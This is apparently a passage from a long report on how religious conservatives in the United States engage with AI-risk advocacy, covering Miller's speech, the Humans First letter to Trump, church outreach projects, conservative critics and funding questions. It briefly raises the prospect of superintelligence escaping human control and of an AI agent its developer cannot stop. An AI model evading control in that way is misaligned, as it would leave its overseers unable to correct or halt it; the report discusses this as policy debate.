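Miller predicted that superintelligence would ruin four other things conservatives value: education, work, marriage and religion. AI tutors would teach children the values of the people who built them. Once machines could do every job, including any new ones, families would live on government payments. Young people would come to prefer an artificial partner that knew everything and never made demands. Miller called superintelligence a false god. He said that many AI developers had rejected traditional faith and now expected an all-knowing machine to meet their spiritual needs.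 He argued that such a machine could not offer real love, mercy or salvation.

The Vatican had made a similar point in January 2025, when it warned that AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Bible because it seems to speak. But the charge of idolatry applies only to people who treat the machine as a god. An engineer could build a superintelligence without worshiping it and still lose control of it. A legislator deciding whether to ban superintelligence would therefore still need Miller's argument about danger.

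Miller claimed that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone. When a skeptic pointed out afterwards that thousands of well-informed people work at AI companies, he narrowed the claim to people who know about AI risk and safety. But those people may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

Miller also rejected the argument that America must build superintelligence before China does. In his view, both countries would lose to the machine, and neither will want to keep racing once they realize this. He is right that a race makes no sense if superintelligence would destroy whichever country built it, but both governments would have to believe that it would. If Chinese leaders thought they could control a superintelligence, they would still be tempted to build one in secret, so a ban would need inspections as well as persuasion.

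He asked for a worldwide shutdown of the work and a campaign to stigmatize anyone who continued it. He called the developers traitors to their nation and apostates, and compared the spread of AI systems to mass immigration. This language may suit an audience of nationalists, but it may also make it harder to cooperate with worried people inside AI companies, or with Christians who think both immigrants and AI developers bear God's image.

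Miller thought the speech had gone well. He got good questions and several requests from conservative media, including an interview with Joe Allen of *War Room*. Other speakers at the conference also attacked AI, often for different reasons. Hawley spoke about unemployment, for example, and another speaker about censorship. Miller's account is some evidence that national conservatives will listen to a warning about extinction. But nobody surveyed the audience before and after, so his account does not show how many changed their minds or which of his arguments worked.

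### The Humans First letter

In May 2026 Miller joined more than 60 people, most of them Trump supporters, in a letter asking the president to require tests of the most powerful AI models. Humans First, which calls itself a conservative social movement, organized the letter. Its chair is Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party activist. Axios reported the letter on May 18 in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

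WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reports that about three dozen of the signers were church leaders. They therefore made up more than half the list, but Bannon and Kremer got most of the attention. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names several others, including Toscano, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

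These signers asked for much more than Moore and Rodriguez had a year earlier. They wanted an executive order barring companies from releasing a potentially dangerous model until the government had tested and approved it. They compared this to the controls on nuclear material and aircraft. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes them as saying "no private corporation" should be able to deploy such technology on its own authority.

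Many pastors signed the letter, but its case was mainly about national security. The signers warned of bioweapons and attacks on power plants, banks and elections, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. A legislator who does not share the pastors' theology could accept all of this, so the letter is not much of a test of whether a religious argument can persuade Republicans.

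Trump did not do what they asked. On May 21, days after the letter, he canceled the signing of a weaker order based on voluntary controls, according to NDTV's *MAGA Divided Over AI As Trump Pushes For Rapid Expansion*. On June 2 he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Its details are secret, and in September a coalition urged him to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

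The government now reviews some models before release, but companies do not need its approval. The letter may have contributed to this, but a more likely cause is Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is extraordinarily good at breaking into computer systems. Aalok Mehta, an AI policy expert at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had "spooked the federal government."

Humans First has since connected AI to other conservative causes. In October it proposed export controls and visa restrictions as part of an "America First AI Policy," according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Export controls could appeal to conservatives who worry more about China than about AI. They also help answer the main objection to slowing down, because the United States has less to fear from being careful if China cannot get the best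 chips.

### Taking the subject to congregations

Two other projects try to reach churches before politicians. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thinkers and technologists together, started theirs in October 2025. They are writing lessons on AI for pastors, imams and religious teachers, with discussion guides and short videos. They also plan a website that will direct believers to public consultations and other ways to take part in policy.

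The pilot covers nondenominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The Future of Life Institute funds it through a grant program, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) acknowledges this in its title. Southern California has many conservative evangelicals, but churches near the technology industry may not be representative of those in Alabama or Oklahoma.

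Faith Leaders for Secure AI is a project of Steinhauser's organization. Its most prominent member is Michael Grayston, a pastor near Austin, Texas. In November 2025, he led a discussion at his church about teenagers' use of AI companions. He told Chow he feared that a young person in a crisis would turn to "my friend AI" and become more and more isolated.

The Alliance for Secure AI's draft web page for the project, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, offers pastors a handbook with ideas for sermons and an eight-week course for small groups. It compares them to the prophet Ezekiel, whom God appointed as a watchman to warn his people of danger. By this comparison, a pastor who thinks he knows too little about technology can still speak, since a watchman has to raise the alarm but does not have to know how to fight. But a watchman must also recognize the danger, and a pastor who cannot tell a serious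 warning from a foolish one may frighten people for nothing.

The project invited faith leaders to an online meeting on June 23, 2026. Members do not have to support a law, make a public statement or give money, so membership numbers will be a poor measure of how many want new laws, as with Prison Fellowship's Second Chance Month. The page does not name a funder.

### Religious conservatives with other priorities

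Many religious conservatives disagree with these campaigns, and some of their reasons are good. CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House and a Southern Baptist, told Fox Business that fears about AI were "a Chinese psy-op," an operation to manipulate American opinion. He offered no proof in that interview, and American researchers had been warning about AI for years. But China would gain if American companies stopped developing AI and Chinese companies did not. Christians who believe the Chinese government persecutes the church have a further reason to fear this.

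Johnson's concern about China is compatible with some restrictions. In November he supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Conservatives who want to beat China and those who fear superintelligence can both support this policy, even if they disagree about the danger.

Others put religious liberty first. Daniel Trippie directs faith engagement at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In *AI and the Unforeseen Consequences for Religious Liberty*, Trippie (2026) fears that AI systems will misrepresent Christian teaching because many of the people who build them know little about religion or dislike it. He notes that China uses AI to track church attendance and scan worshipers' faces. He wants companies to consult clergy and seminaries, and he wants federal standards that protect religious freedom.

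Trippie's argument has an advantage over warnings about extinction, because the surveillance he describes is already happening. But his remedies would do little about loss of control, since a company could consult seminaries and still release an AI agent that it could not stop. He also prefers federal standards, while the evangelical association defends state laws, although a federal law that set only a minimum could satisfy both.

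Some Christians doubt that law can solve the problem. Blaze Media's *It's a big deal that the landmark new AI agreement is shockingly* quotes the apostle Paul, "the letter kills, but the Spirit gives life," and argues that trying to slow AI through new laws is self-defeating. But Paul was writing about how people are saved, and a law can prevent a great deal of harm without making anybody good. Christians who agree with Paul have still supported laws against prison rape.

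The investor Peter Thiel has suggested in lectures that the antichrist, the enemy of Christ in Christian prophecy, might use people's fear of AI to gain political power. An evangelical who expects the antichrist to rule the whole world could see a worldwide ban like Miller's as a step toward that rule. Thiel's suggestion astonished Andrea Sparks, who campaigns in Texas against the online exploitation of children. She told Chow that God commands people to love one another and that AI companions draw them away from doing so. Her reply does not address Thiel's fear of a world government, but few of the laws that American churches have requested would create one.

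Broad restrictions on AI could also hurt Christians who use it in ministry. Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches in Rome, advises Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about Catholicism at any hour. He also sees value in using AI to translate the Bible. Yet he has taught courses on the dangers of AI companions and counseled the mother of a boy who killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. He seems to see no contradiction in this, and a rule could restrict autonomous superintelligence without affecting a chatbot that explains the catechism.

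### Trump's response to the alarm

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. His post drew more than 150 million views. "It's going to be fine," Trump told a reporter who asked about the danger. "We'll always have something to stop them." On another occasion that week, he said his only concern was what would happen if the United States did not win.

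On September 14, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress, Trump wrote that the people predicting AI would destroy the world had said the same about climate change. He called them part of the radical left, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump szerint nem veszélyes a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). If Republicans come to see AI risk as another liberal cause like climate change, conservatives will be much harder to persuade, and a pastor who raises it will first have to convince people that he has not changed sides.

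The pope disagreed with Trump without naming him. He told reporters on September 28 that he was not panicking, but that experts' concerns deserved serious attention and were not "fake news."

The next day Trump signed an agreement with the heads of six companies, who promised internal controls and outside auditors. This was a modest concession, since a week or two earlier he had seen nothing to worry about. But the agreement is voluntary, and Sacks presented it as an alternative to new legislation. In an interview published on October 1, Trump said, "I'm not going to kill a thing based on phony threats." He does not seem to have changed his mind since.

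His party may be less united than this suggests. Only 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of AI in a poll published the same day. Several Republican candidates had broken with him over data centers, and after the election a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, became one of three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety. But people who object to a data center near their homes may be worried about their water supply and electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

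### Who pays for the campaigns

Critics on the right say that secular AI safety groups are using religious and conservative people as a front. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile commentary, claims that effective altruists founded Humans First and then left their names off its website. It also claims that they worked with the Future of Life Institute to recruit Allen, Miller's interviewer, as a co-founder.

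Critics also fault Humans First for having allies on the left. Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News, in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*, that the group had enlisted Green Party figures and activists aligned with the Democrats for its protests against data centers. These alliances do not show that the group's conservatives are insincere, since Prison Fellowship worked with the ACLU and George Soros's foundation without giving up its own beliefs.

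The Future of Life Institute has been involved in several of these efforts. It hosted the 2025 letter to Trump, and its representatives sent the letter to journalists. It pays for the AI and Faith project, and one of its staff signed the Humans First letter. The institute's *Finances* lists more than 1,500 donations since 2014. Musk paid for its first grant program, and Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, gave it a large unconditional donation in 2021. It is unclear who pays for Humans First.

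The most natural reply is that the religious leaders already believed these things. The Southern Baptists issued their first statement on AI in 2019, and the pope's belief in the dignity of work did not come from an American nonprofit. Toscano told Chow that AI developed without the wisdom of religious communities was "doomed to create something that will not be good for people." He therefore has his own reason to want believers involved. Kremer accuses lawmakers who do nothing about AI of taking the industry's money.

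The wording of the 2025 letter is also evidence that the institute did not simply dictate it. In 2023 the institute had organized a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but Moore and Rodriguez wrote that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down, and they insisted on winning the race.

A funder's choice of subjects can influence even sincere people. If the institute pays for a church's lessons on AI, it can help determine whether members hear more about loss of control or unemployment. Members may find the lessons convincing and never learn what another group would have taught them. A church could reduce this risk by choosing its own teachers and including someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

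Disclosure also matters. The AI and Faith project announced its funding on the first day, so nobody can expose it later. The letter to Trump did not mention the institute's help, and readers learned about it from TIME. A pastor who signs such a letter should find out who wrote it and who is paying for the campaign before a reporter asks him.
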